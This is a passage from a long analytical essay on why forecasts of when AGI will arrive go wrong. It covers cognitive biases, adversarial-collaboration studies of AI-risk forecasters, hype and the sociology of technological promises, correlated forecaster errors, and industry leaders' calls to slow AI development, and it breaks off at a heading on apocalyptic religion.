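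One question about AGI itself in the 2022 tournament will soon have an answer. Forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1 percent and domain experts at 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

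## Which habits of thought make a decisive event seem close?

Company leaders have mostly set their AI deadlines too early, while most other forecasters have expected too little progress. A psychological account of bad AI forecasts therefore has to explain errors in both directions. Psychologists have demonstrated several relevant biases in experiments on ordinary tasks, but there is much less evidence about AI forecasters. Some of the proposed explanations are only accusations that one side makes against the other.

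### Deadlines for one's own work

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, even when similar projects have overrun before. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. In 1994 Roger Buehler and colleagues asked students when they would finish their theses. The average prediction was 34 days, and the average thesis took 56. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it could, the students still predicted an average of only 49 days.

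Company leaders' forecasts fit this pattern. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million fully self-driving cars a year later. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists this among several failed predictions about self-driving cars. But a chief executive also has commercial reasons to announce an early date, so missed deadlines alone can't show that the planning fallacy was the cause.

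The planning fallacy concerns predictions about one's own work, so it is a poor explanation for early dates predicted by people outside the companies. In Buehler's experiments, observers who predicted when someone else would finish tended to guess too late. Something similar might help explain why outsiders have underestimated AI companies, but this is only an analogy.

### First steps and single performances

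Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who criticised early AI, took the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI research moves along a continuum that ends in human-level AI, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards a moon landing.

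The early researchers' mistake about chess shows why the fallacy is tempting. People use planning, memory and study to play chess well, so the researchers expected a machine that played well to have those abilities too. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains that general abilities make it possible to learn chess, but that there is "no clear path from the specific to the general".

Leading AI researchers have committed the first-step fallacy in the past. But some first steps do bring a distant goal closer. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted 12 seconds and was a step towards the airliner. A monkey can't reach the moon by climbing trees because trees are only so tall, so anyone who accuses a modern forecaster of the fallacy should say what limit current methods will reach.

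The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) describes a related error in an essay on mistaken predictions. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that they also know what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old baby can play. This inference works for people because human abilities tend to go together. Brooks complains that people make the same assumption about software, although the image-labelling systems of the time could produce only the label.

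The error is easier to make when tests and programs are named after human abilities. Mitchell describes how AI systems outscored people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", which led to headlines about computers reading better than humans, though the tests covered only a narrow part of that skill. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott advised programmers who had called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood.

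Chatbots can now easily answer Brooks's questions about Frisbees, but it is still a mistake to judge AI by human patterns of ability. METR's time horizons for Claude models are hours long for programming but only minutes long for making coffee, while a person who could do the programming could also make the coffee.

The same inference can also make AI look worse than it is. Brooks gives the example of a hardware shop employee who sends a customer looking for an electrical fitting to the garden tools. The customer sensibly decides not to ask that employee anything else. Someone who treats a chatbot this way will dismiss it after one silly mistake, even if it can also prove theorems. The headlines show that journalists have generalised too much from single performances, but it is only alleged that forecasters' dates depend on this error.

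Brooks lists seven errors in all:

| Error | One of Brooks's examples |
|---|---|
| Overestimating a technology in the short run and underestimating it in the long run | The US came close to cancelling GPS again and again, but it now helps to run the electricity grid |
| Treating a future technology as magic without limits | Isaac Newton, if someone handed him an iPhone, might not guess that it needs recharging |
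| Inferring general competence from one performance | The Frisbee photograph |
| Using one word for many different abilities | "Learning" to use chopsticks is very different from "learning" a tune |
| Assuming that exponential growth will continue | The storage on an iPod doubled every year until 2007, then stopped |
| Imagining one new technology in an otherwise unchanged world | In *Blade Runner*, a detective calls a humanlike robot from a pay phone |
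| Underestimating how long deployment takes | A van drove itself for 20 kilometres on a German motorway in 1987, but self-driving cars were still not in general use thirty years later |

The last error concerns when AI will change the world, so someone could avoid it completely and still expect AGI next year.

### The pull of a detailed story

A detailed scenario makes an outcome easy to imagine, and people tend to judge easily imagined outcomes as likely. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because every case of an invasion and a break is also a case of a break.

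Suppose a forecast of AGI requires five independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the forecast will probably turn out false even though each step is likely.

The steps in a real AI forecast are rarely independent, since whatever makes one happen may help or hinder the next. If five steps each have an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five could be anywhere from zero to 80 percent, depending on how they are related. A forecaster can avoid this problem by estimating the chance of each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. If each of those estimates is 80 percent, the chance of all five is 33 percent, however the steps are related.

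That is the probability of one particular story, and AGI could also arrive in other ways. If three independent routes each have a 33 percent chance of producing AGI by the same date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70 percent. Sceptics can misuse the multiplication too, because dividing a forecast into ten steps at 80 percent each gives 11 percent even if several of the steps aren't necessary.

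The bias is well established, including among professional forecasters. We can reasonably infer from it, though not conclude with certainty, that scenarios such as *AI 2027* make their readers expect AGI too soon.

### Habits that make AGI seem further away

People are bad at judging exponential growth by eye. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series of exponentially growing pollution figures and asked them to continue it, and the answers were far too low. Suppose the longest task an AI model can do has grown from half an hour to one hour in four months. Someone who adds another half hour every four months will expect four-hour tasks in two years. If the length keeps doubling, the longest task will be 64 hours.

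AI forecasts have often fallen below the trend, as we would expect from this bias. But some forecasters recognized the exponential trend and expected it to slow down, as Todd did when he chose numbers halfway between a fast trend and a slower one.

Brooks gives a good example of why they might expect that. An iPod costing about $400 held 10 gigabytes in 2003 and 160 in 2007, so capacity doubled every year. Ten more years of doubling would have produced an iPod with about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best one in 2017 had 128. Once people could carry all their music, they stopped paying for more space. Brooks says that exponential growth can fail because it meets a physical limit, because customers stop wanting more, or because the process was never exponential. He put AI in the last group and called the success of deep learning "an isolated event". That is hard to believe after nine more years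 of rapid improvement, though AI could still run into physical limits or a lack of customers.

Another habit is to expect familiar conditions to continue. This usually works well, and predicting no change beat most individual participants in the 2022 tournament. It works badly when conditions do change. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that superforecasters in that tournament expected AI to win its first Mathematical Olympiad gold medal in 2035, while experts expected 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025.

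Some sceptics go further and assume that machines will never do what they can't do yet. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was a hostile critic and may have been unfair to Dreyfus, but robots were playing ping-pong by the 1980s.

People who have seen AI hype collapse may also overcorrect. When Mitchell finished her PhD in 1990, someone advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. In 2021 she wrote that the cycle of booms and disappointments was likely to continue, and listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next year. Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month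 into a first programming class. That may have been true, but less than nine years later AI was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code, according to one of its managers.

Brooks saw the danger of overcorrection. He quotes Arthur C. Clarke's rule that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, they are very probably wrong, and admits that he should perhaps be wary of it himself. Neither he nor Mitchell gave a date for AGI that has since passed, and we can't tell from two people how common overcorrection is, so it remains a plausible but unproven allegation.

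### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagree about AI because of careless reasoning, a long and careful discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an extreme collapse lasting at least a million years. The question was about how dangerous AI is, not when AGI will arrive.

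The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. The institute expected them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10 percent, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight weeks the two groups read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

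| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' arguments contributed little even to the small drop in the concerned group's forecasts. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the stalemate, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the 2022 tournament, where neither side moved the other much during four months of discussion.

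Structured debate also fails to produce agreement on some subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes collaborations between scholars with opposing theories. About 34 percent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

Both groups in the AI study expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. So many of them were arguing about what would happen after something like AGI arrived.

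The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and had more faith in theoretical arguments with several steps. Such arguments are open to the objection that probabilities shrink quickly when multiplied. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* replied that people who predict a break with history have to explain how it would happen, while their opponents can simply point to the past. Another noted that the concerned group thought human survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right.

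The study had 22 participants, all chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how most people would respond to the arguments. It also can't show which group was biased. It is some evidence against the idea that either side would change its mind if it listened properly.

### Why someone might feel like a privileged witness

A third reader suspected the concerned group of a more personal bias. If people who work on AI safety are right, the reader wrote, they are "some of the most important people" in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by admitting that the risk is 2 or 3 percent rather than 0.1 percent. The two groups do have different motives, but people don't necessarily act on their motives. Armstrong and Sotala tested the related idea that people expect AGI just in time to save their own lives, and found little support for it.

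Moral urgency could have a similar effect. Someone who thinks AGI might be catastrophic has good reason to prepare for an early date, because preparing ten years too soon wastes some effort, while preparing ten years too late could be fatal. They can easily slip from "we should be ready by 2028" to "it will happen by 2028". But the most accurate participants in the 2022 tournament were about as worried as the least accurate, so there is little sign so far that worry distorts short-run forecasts.

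Early access to new models gives people real information, but it can also give them too much confidence in their own impressions. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower. AI has improved a lot since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging its effect on their own work.

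These feelings could all contribute to chronocentrism, the belief that one's own time is uniquely important. The belief is natural, because people know far more about the problems of their own time than about those of any other. It is also hard to test, since some periods really are more important than others. The Pew Research Center found that roughly four in ten American adults hold a related but more extreme belief, that humanity has reached the end times.

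The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues studied such beliefs in more detail in *End of world beliefs are common* (2026). They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 American adults. To vary the sample, they recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. Felton's *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (2026) reports that 28.9 percent agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

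The questionnaire asked how near respondents thought the end was, whether humans or a divine force would cause it, how much personal control they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each person then answered questions about one of five types of global risk, chosen at random. One type was technological risk, which included unregulated AI. Respondents rated how severe their assigned risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme responses: spending 10 percent of GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, or overthrowing the government and social order.

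*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. People who expected a divine force to end the world were less willing to support such action. These patterns held after Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. End-of-the-world beliefs accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

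The study can't show what causes what. Believing that the end is near may make AI look more dangerous, or people who already find AI dangerous may conclude that the end is near. The participants were members of the public, and the study didn't cover when they thought AGI would arrive. It does show that expecting to see the end of the world is common, so AI forecasters would not need to be unusual to expect it too. The claims that they do, and that this affects the dates they predict for AGI, are still only allegations.

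Feeling important may also be comforting. Billet told the broadcaster DW that people who think they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others.

### Checks on one's own reasoning

Forecasters can't easily tell from the inside whether they have any of these biases, but they can run some checks.

- Write down a probability for several dates before reading someone else's scenario, and again afterwards. If the numbers have changed, find the fact that changed them. If there isn't one, go back to the first set.
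- Calculate where a trend leads instead of judging by eye. Then write down what could stop it, such as a shortage of electricity or money, and roughly when.
- When forecasting one's own project, look up how late similar projects were, and ask someone who doesn't work on it.
- Keep two dates, one for when to be ready and one for when AGI has a 50 percent chance of having arrived.
- Imagine equally good evidence about a duller technology. If it would not be convincing there, it should not be convincing about AI.
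- Name something that could happen in the next year or two that would change the forecast, and work out the new probability if it happens and if it doesn't.

In the last check, a person's two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average out to their current one. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and names an event with a 20 percent chance of happening. Their estimate will fall to 6.2 percent if the event happens and rise to 29.7 percent if it doesn't. One-fifth of 6.2 plus four-fifths of 29.7 is 25.

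The same rule applies to dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and would raise that to 60 percent if, by the end of 2027, AI agents could run a small business unaided. If the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the agents will succeed, they must lower the estimate to 20 percent if the agents fail.

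## Which social pressures make near or distant dates spread?

Most people who give a date for AGI start from forecasts they have read or heard from colleagues, and many work for companies, universities or campaigns that gain or lose depending on what other people expect. A date can therefore become popular for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. These pressures can help both near and distant dates spread, but they are hard to measure.

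### How promises attract money and create obligations

Sociologists have studied promises about new technology since the 1990s, in a field they call the sociology of expectations (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*). They mostly study how a forecast affects people in the present, not whether it is accurate. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as looking "at the future" instead of into it. They quote Harro van Lente, an early contributor to the field, who wrote that technological promises "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions".

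A promise can bring money and people to a technology long before there is anything to sell. Whoever accepts the money then has to deliver, so a possibility turns into a target. Competitors set their own targets because they don't want to be left behind. If enough effort follows, the promise may come true partly because people believed it.

A promise can fail even when people believe it. Brown and Michael interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. Many remembered a time of higher hopes and fewer doubts, before it became clear how hard it would be to stop patients' bodies rejecting the organs. The Expectations Network's *About the network*, a page by researchers who study such promises, describes early hype as "often vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". But these researchers tend to study technologies that are famous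 for hype, so their cases can't show how often promises fail in general.

People who make promises often don't suffer the consequences when those promises fail. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs gain immediately when a promise raises their company's share price, while investors, patients and the public bear most of the later losses. By then the entrepreneurs may have moved on to another technology.

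### An AI company raises money

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies these ideas to AGI. Ordinary hype usually fades within a few years, when a product disappoints. "Deep hype" lasts longer because the promised transformation of civilisation has no definite date, so the promise is nearly impossible to check now. Belsunces Gonçalves analyses statements by company leaders and other prominent figures, and most of the examples concern OpenAI. The statements fit the following sequence.

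1. The company announces an aim that means different things to different people. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Since nobody agrees on what AGI is, an investor can imagine profits and a doctor can imagine cures.
2. Investors pay for the possibility. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, the largest funding round by a private technology start-up up to that time.
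3. The money creates obligations. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial test for AGI, which OpenAI would meet by generating at least $100 billion in profits.
4. Other companies and governments respond. President Trump endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, and its supporters justified it by the need to stay competitive.
5. The company uses its latest results to support the next promise. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published evidence that larger models perform better, and the success of ChatGPT made investors more willing to believe it.

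The fifth step would also occur in an honest and successful research programme. If more computing power does produce better models, a company that promises better models in return for money is describing a plan. Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as "not technically feasible", but mostly cites other critics for this rather than arguing for it. Without that assumption, the sequence explains why money flows towards AGI but doesn't show whether the money is wasted.

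Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that changes in predicted dates "often reflect funding cycles", and gives a short list of forecasts as evidence. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't compare the timing of these forecasts with that of funding rounds. The list also includes Shane Legg's forecast of even odds by 2028, a date he has kept since 2011.

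A proper test would require collecting every forecast by each company leader and checking whether the predicted dates move closer just before the company raises money. Even a clear pattern would be ambiguous, because companies like to raise money soon after they release an impressive model, and such a model is also a good reason to predict AGI sooner.

The theory of deep hype fits vague promises better than near dates. A company that wanted attention without having to deliver would do better to promise AGI in 2045 than in 2027. Belsunces Gonçalves replies that promoters present AGI as both near and distant, which lets them demand urgent investment while avoiding a deadline. That is a fair criticism of forecasts such as "as early as 2026, or much later". But if near, distant and hedged dates are all treated as hype, no forecast could be evidence against the theory.

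### Are people closest to the work less certain?

In a 1990 book about nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described how people's uncertainty about a piece of knowledge varies with their distance from the work that produced it. He called the pattern the certainty trough. Uncertainty is high among the people who make the knowledge, because they know about the failed tests and the awkward judgements. It is low among committed users, who are further away and see only the finished result. It rises again among people who are alienated from the enterprise or support a competing one.

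The blog post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) discusses Barry Goldwater, who wanted more money for bombers and told voters during his 1964 presidential campaign that missiles were inaccurate. According to the post, his doubts came from politics as well as distance, so a single scale from "close" to "far" mixes the two.

AI timelines fit the trough in some respects. The AI Futures Project hedged its forecasts, but newspapers treated 2027 as a much firmer date than the group had. Brown and Michael add that one scientist can occupy two places on the graph, as a cautious researcher in the laboratory and a confident entrepreneur in front of investors. Amodei was a researcher before he ran a company, so he could easily do the same.

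AI timelines don't fit MacKenzie's graph in other respects. In the interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, academics were more sceptical about explosive progress than researchers at leading AI companies were. The opposite should be true if the people closest to the work are the least certain. Company researchers are hard to place on the graph, though, because they make AI and also use it all day in their jobs.

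Myanna Lahsen had the same difficulty when she observed and interviewed climate modellers. She found it hard to separate the producers of climate models from the users, and modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting faults in the models they had built. Working closely on a model can give people better information about it, but it can also make them more attached to it. And building AI models doesn't make someone an expert on what AI will be like in 2035, because predictions about that year can't be checked yet.

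Carlini (2025), an AI researcher, asked readers of a personal website questions about AI, including how well it would do in a programming contest by 2027. Readers answered with ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer. If their confidence had been justified, about nine in ten ranges would contain it, but the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could. Carlini saw the same overconfidence in people who expected AGI soon and in people who thought language models would never be useful.

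The sceptics' overconfidence shows that "uncertainty" here can mean either doubting a claim or being unsure what is true. Goldwater doubted the official claim about missiles, but he may have been quite sure it was false. Similarly, someone can reject every forecast of AGI by 2030 and be as certain about the future as the forecasters.

### How much do twenty forecasts tell us?

Agreement among many informed people about a date is weaker evidence than it seems if they joined the field because they already agreed, if they copied one another, or if they all relied on the same data.

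Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 graduates expect AGI within ten years. If 30 percent of those 200 go to work on AGI, along with 5 percent of the other 800, the field gains 60 people who expect AGI within ten years and 40 who don't. The share who expect it is then 60 percent among the recruits, compared with 20 percent among all the graduates, and this difference can arise without anyone changing their mind or reasoning badly. Selection can happen again when people decide whether to answer a survey, although AI Impacts tried to limit this by keeping its invitation vague.

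Deference can then narrow the range of opinion further. Suppose Ana studies the evidence and settles on 2030. Ben would have said 2045 on his own, but he respects Ana and says 2035. Cara would have said 2050, but she hears both of them and says 2036. All three have behaved sensibly, because a colleague's opinion is evidence. But a journalist who asks them will hear three experts predict AGI by 2036, and won't learn that two of them had independent reasons to expect it much later.

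Forecasters also share sources. Much of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from researchers at the leading companies. Sarma and colleagues point out that these researchers have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. The companies keep the best data private, such as records of who or what wrote each piece of code, so outsiders trying to judge the pace of research have to depend on the same few disclosures.

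Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and computer models, which they call independent. These sources are only partly independent, since survey respondents can read about the models, and people who bet in the markets can read about both. The research community is also small. Kokotajlo, whose work the review discusses, gave feedback on it, as did Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about rapid change. The review also discloses that AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, with people directing and checking the work. If other forecasters rely on the same few chatbots, this reliance could become another shared source of error.

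Suppose each of 20 forecasters typically misses the true date of AGI by 10 years. Statisticians work with the square of the error, which is 100. If the forecasters' errors correlate at 0.6, 60 of that 100 comes from mistakes they all share and the other 40 from each person's own mistakes.

Averaging the 20 forecasts cancels most of the personal mistakes, so their part of the squared error shrinks from 40 to 40/20, or 2. The shared 60 doesn't shrink, because everyone is wrong in the same direction. The total is 62, so the average typically misses by √62, or about 8 years. If the forecasters were independent, the squared error of their average would be 100 divided by the number of forecasters, and about 1.6 of them would be enough to bring it down to 62. The 20 forecasts are therefore about as informative as 1.6 independent ones.

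In general, *n* forecasters whose errors correlate at *r* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters.

| Correlation between errors | What 20 forecasters are worth | What 1,000 forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The average of two independent forecasts tends to be more accurate than the average of any number of forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. The correlated forecasts will also look more reliable than they are. They will typically differ from their average by only about 6 years, and a reader who assumed they were independent would expect that average to be wrong by about 1.4 years, when it would typically be wrong by nearly 8.

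The 0.6 is an assumption, because nobody can measure how closely errors about AGI correlate until AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, which suggests that the correlation is well below 1. But it is probably not small, since superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament both underestimated AI on all four of the tests and contests discussed earlier. Because that shared error was an underestimate, correlation alone is no reason to think that today's popular dates are too early.

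Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, and keeping forecasting institutions independent of the companies whose futures they predict. The arithmetic supports them. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, adding 980 similar forecasters to the original 20 improves the combined forecast less than adding one person whose errors are unrelated to theirs.

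### Reasons to choose a distant date

After the loss of confidence in the 1970s, anyone who predicted AGI soon risked sounding like the people who had been wrong before. According to HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025), many people still saw AGI as "crackpot stuff" in the early 2000s. Other academics decide who gets jobs and grants, so a young researcher who privately expected AGI by 2030 had good reason to write about something else.

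Distant dates are also safer for the people who predict them. Someone who predicts AGI in 2027 could look foolish in thirteen months, but a prediction of 2060 can't be proved wrong before then unless AGI arrives sooner. If it does, people may be too concerned with AGI itself to care about the mistaken date.

Excitement about AGI can make people doubt that it is near. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, writes that excitement about AGI is "white hot, and that makes me suspicious". Suspicion is a reasonable first reaction to a sales pitch, but it is a flawed way to choose a date, because real progress would also cause excitement. Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance that AGI is near whenever other people become excited will be slowest to notice AGI when the evidence for it is strongest.

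Critics have reputations to protect as well. Gary Marcus told the US Senate in May 2023 that AGI was not very close, "despite all of the media hype", as Belsunces Gonçalves recounts. Marcus may still be right, but someone known for doubting AI loses standing by changing their mind, just as someone known for predicting AGI does. Researchers who work on alternatives to today's methods also have a professional interest in finding that those methods have limits.

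Some people have a political interest in making AGI seem distant, or at least harmless. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, opposes an approval regime for AI models. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". His view may be sincere and correct, but it also suits investors who want fewer rules.

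Sceptical forecasts, like promises, can help to make themselves true. Some researchers whom Brown and Michael interviewed had learned from the disappointments of xenotransplantation and were equally cautious about stem cells. Brown and Michael argue that such caution discourages people from supporting a technology. Governments cut funding for AI in the 1970s because progress was slow, and the cuts probably slowed later progress too.

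Most of the evidence for these pressures is anecdotal. In AI Impacts' collection of old forecasts, public forecasts were roughly a decade earlier than survey answers, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of ridicule made people name later dates in public. But ridicule could also have silenced all but the boldest forecasters, and the collection can't rule that out.

### Are near dates marketing?

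Many researchers regard company leaders' claims about AGI as marketing, according to *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025). Some critics extend the charge to warnings of disaster, which on this view tell customers and investors that the product is powerful. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, as saying that "the loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people building it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that those who speak most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

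Marketing can't be the whole explanation, since the AI Futures Project and Sentinel have no AI models to sell and now give similar dates. If near dates were only marketing, AI companies' employees would also know better than to believe them. But in July 2026, more than 1,100 of these employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is hard to explain as marketing, because an individual engineer gains very little from making the whole industry sound powerful and could lose money if a slowdown reduced the value of their shares.

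The letter is fairly good evidence that many insiders take rapid progress seriously, though asking for the means to slow down is a smaller commitment than slowing down, and the signers were self-selected and may not be typical of their colleagues. It is much weaker evidence that they are right, because they work at a handful of companies, hear the same news and talk to one another. If their errors correlated at 0.6, 1,100 of them would provide less information than two independent forecasters.

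### The comparison with conspiracy theories

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) goes further than the charge of marketing and finds parallels between the idea of AGI and conspiracy thinking. He calls a machine that is smarter than people and can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality", and describes how the idea rose from obscurity over the more than ten years he reported on AI. He quotes the ethicist Shannon Vallor, who points out that computers and the internet existed when people promoted them as the future, whereas "AGI doesn't exist".

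Vallor is right about the difference, but it doesn't show whether AGI is close. Aeroplanes didn't exist in 1902, a year before the first powered flight. An idea's obscure origins are also weak evidence against it, since most ideas that later succeed start with few supporters.

The comparison with conspiracy theories works best for the vaguest claims. If AGI has no agreed definition and the speaker gives no date, any new product can count as a sign that it is coming and any failure as a delay. Such a belief is as hard to refute as a conspiracy theory that treats missing evidence as proof of a cover-up.

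The comparison with conspiracy theories works much less well for forecasts with stated milestones and probabilities. Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, and he published his reasons both times. Conspiracy theorists don't usually grade their own predictions in public. The people who signed the July letter work with the technology every day, and AI companies announce that they are trying to build AGI, so there is no hidden plot to uncover. Heaven wrote his article in October 2025, before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. That result makes "unmoored from reality" harder to defend, though it doesn't prove that AGI is near.

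### Company leaders call for a slowdown

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued for slower AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely, but doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and claimed its potential market was worth $30 trillion.

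A public statement is stronger evidence of sincere belief when the speaker stands to lose something by making it. A rule that slows every company equally might hurt a leading company little, because it would help that company keep its lead. It would hurt trailing companies more, so Altman's support is slightly stronger evidence than Amodei's, although anyone can respond favourably to an essay without losing much.

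Sacks suggested a more demanding test. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. If a company slowed down alone and lost customers, we would have strong evidence that it meant what it said. We would learn less from a refusal, because the company's leaders might sincerely want a slowdown but think that a less careful competitor would take their place.

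Sacks also objects to the details of the proposed rules. In October he wrote that a safety bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that more companies will cross as computing gets cheaper. Sacks called a plan Amodei published in November "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

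The charge fits some parts of that plan better than others. Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. But he also proposed that the government should be able to block risky training, and that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Those rules would most restrict whichever company had the strongest model.

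Amodei's dates could be sincere even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, because a company that expects AGI next year has more reason to want control over the rules than one that expects it in 2050.

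## Is belief in imminent AGI a form of apocalyptic religion?

Some critics think people who expect AGI soon are repeating an old religious pattern, in which a corrupt world is about to end and a perfect one will replace it. Scholars of religion have studied the resemblance for about twenty years. In *AI apocalypse?*, Fauria (2025) asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil whether he considered AI to be his religion, and Kurzweil eventually said yes. The resemblance helps explain why ideas about AGI attract people, but it is poor evidence about when AGI will arrive.

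### Heaven inside a computer

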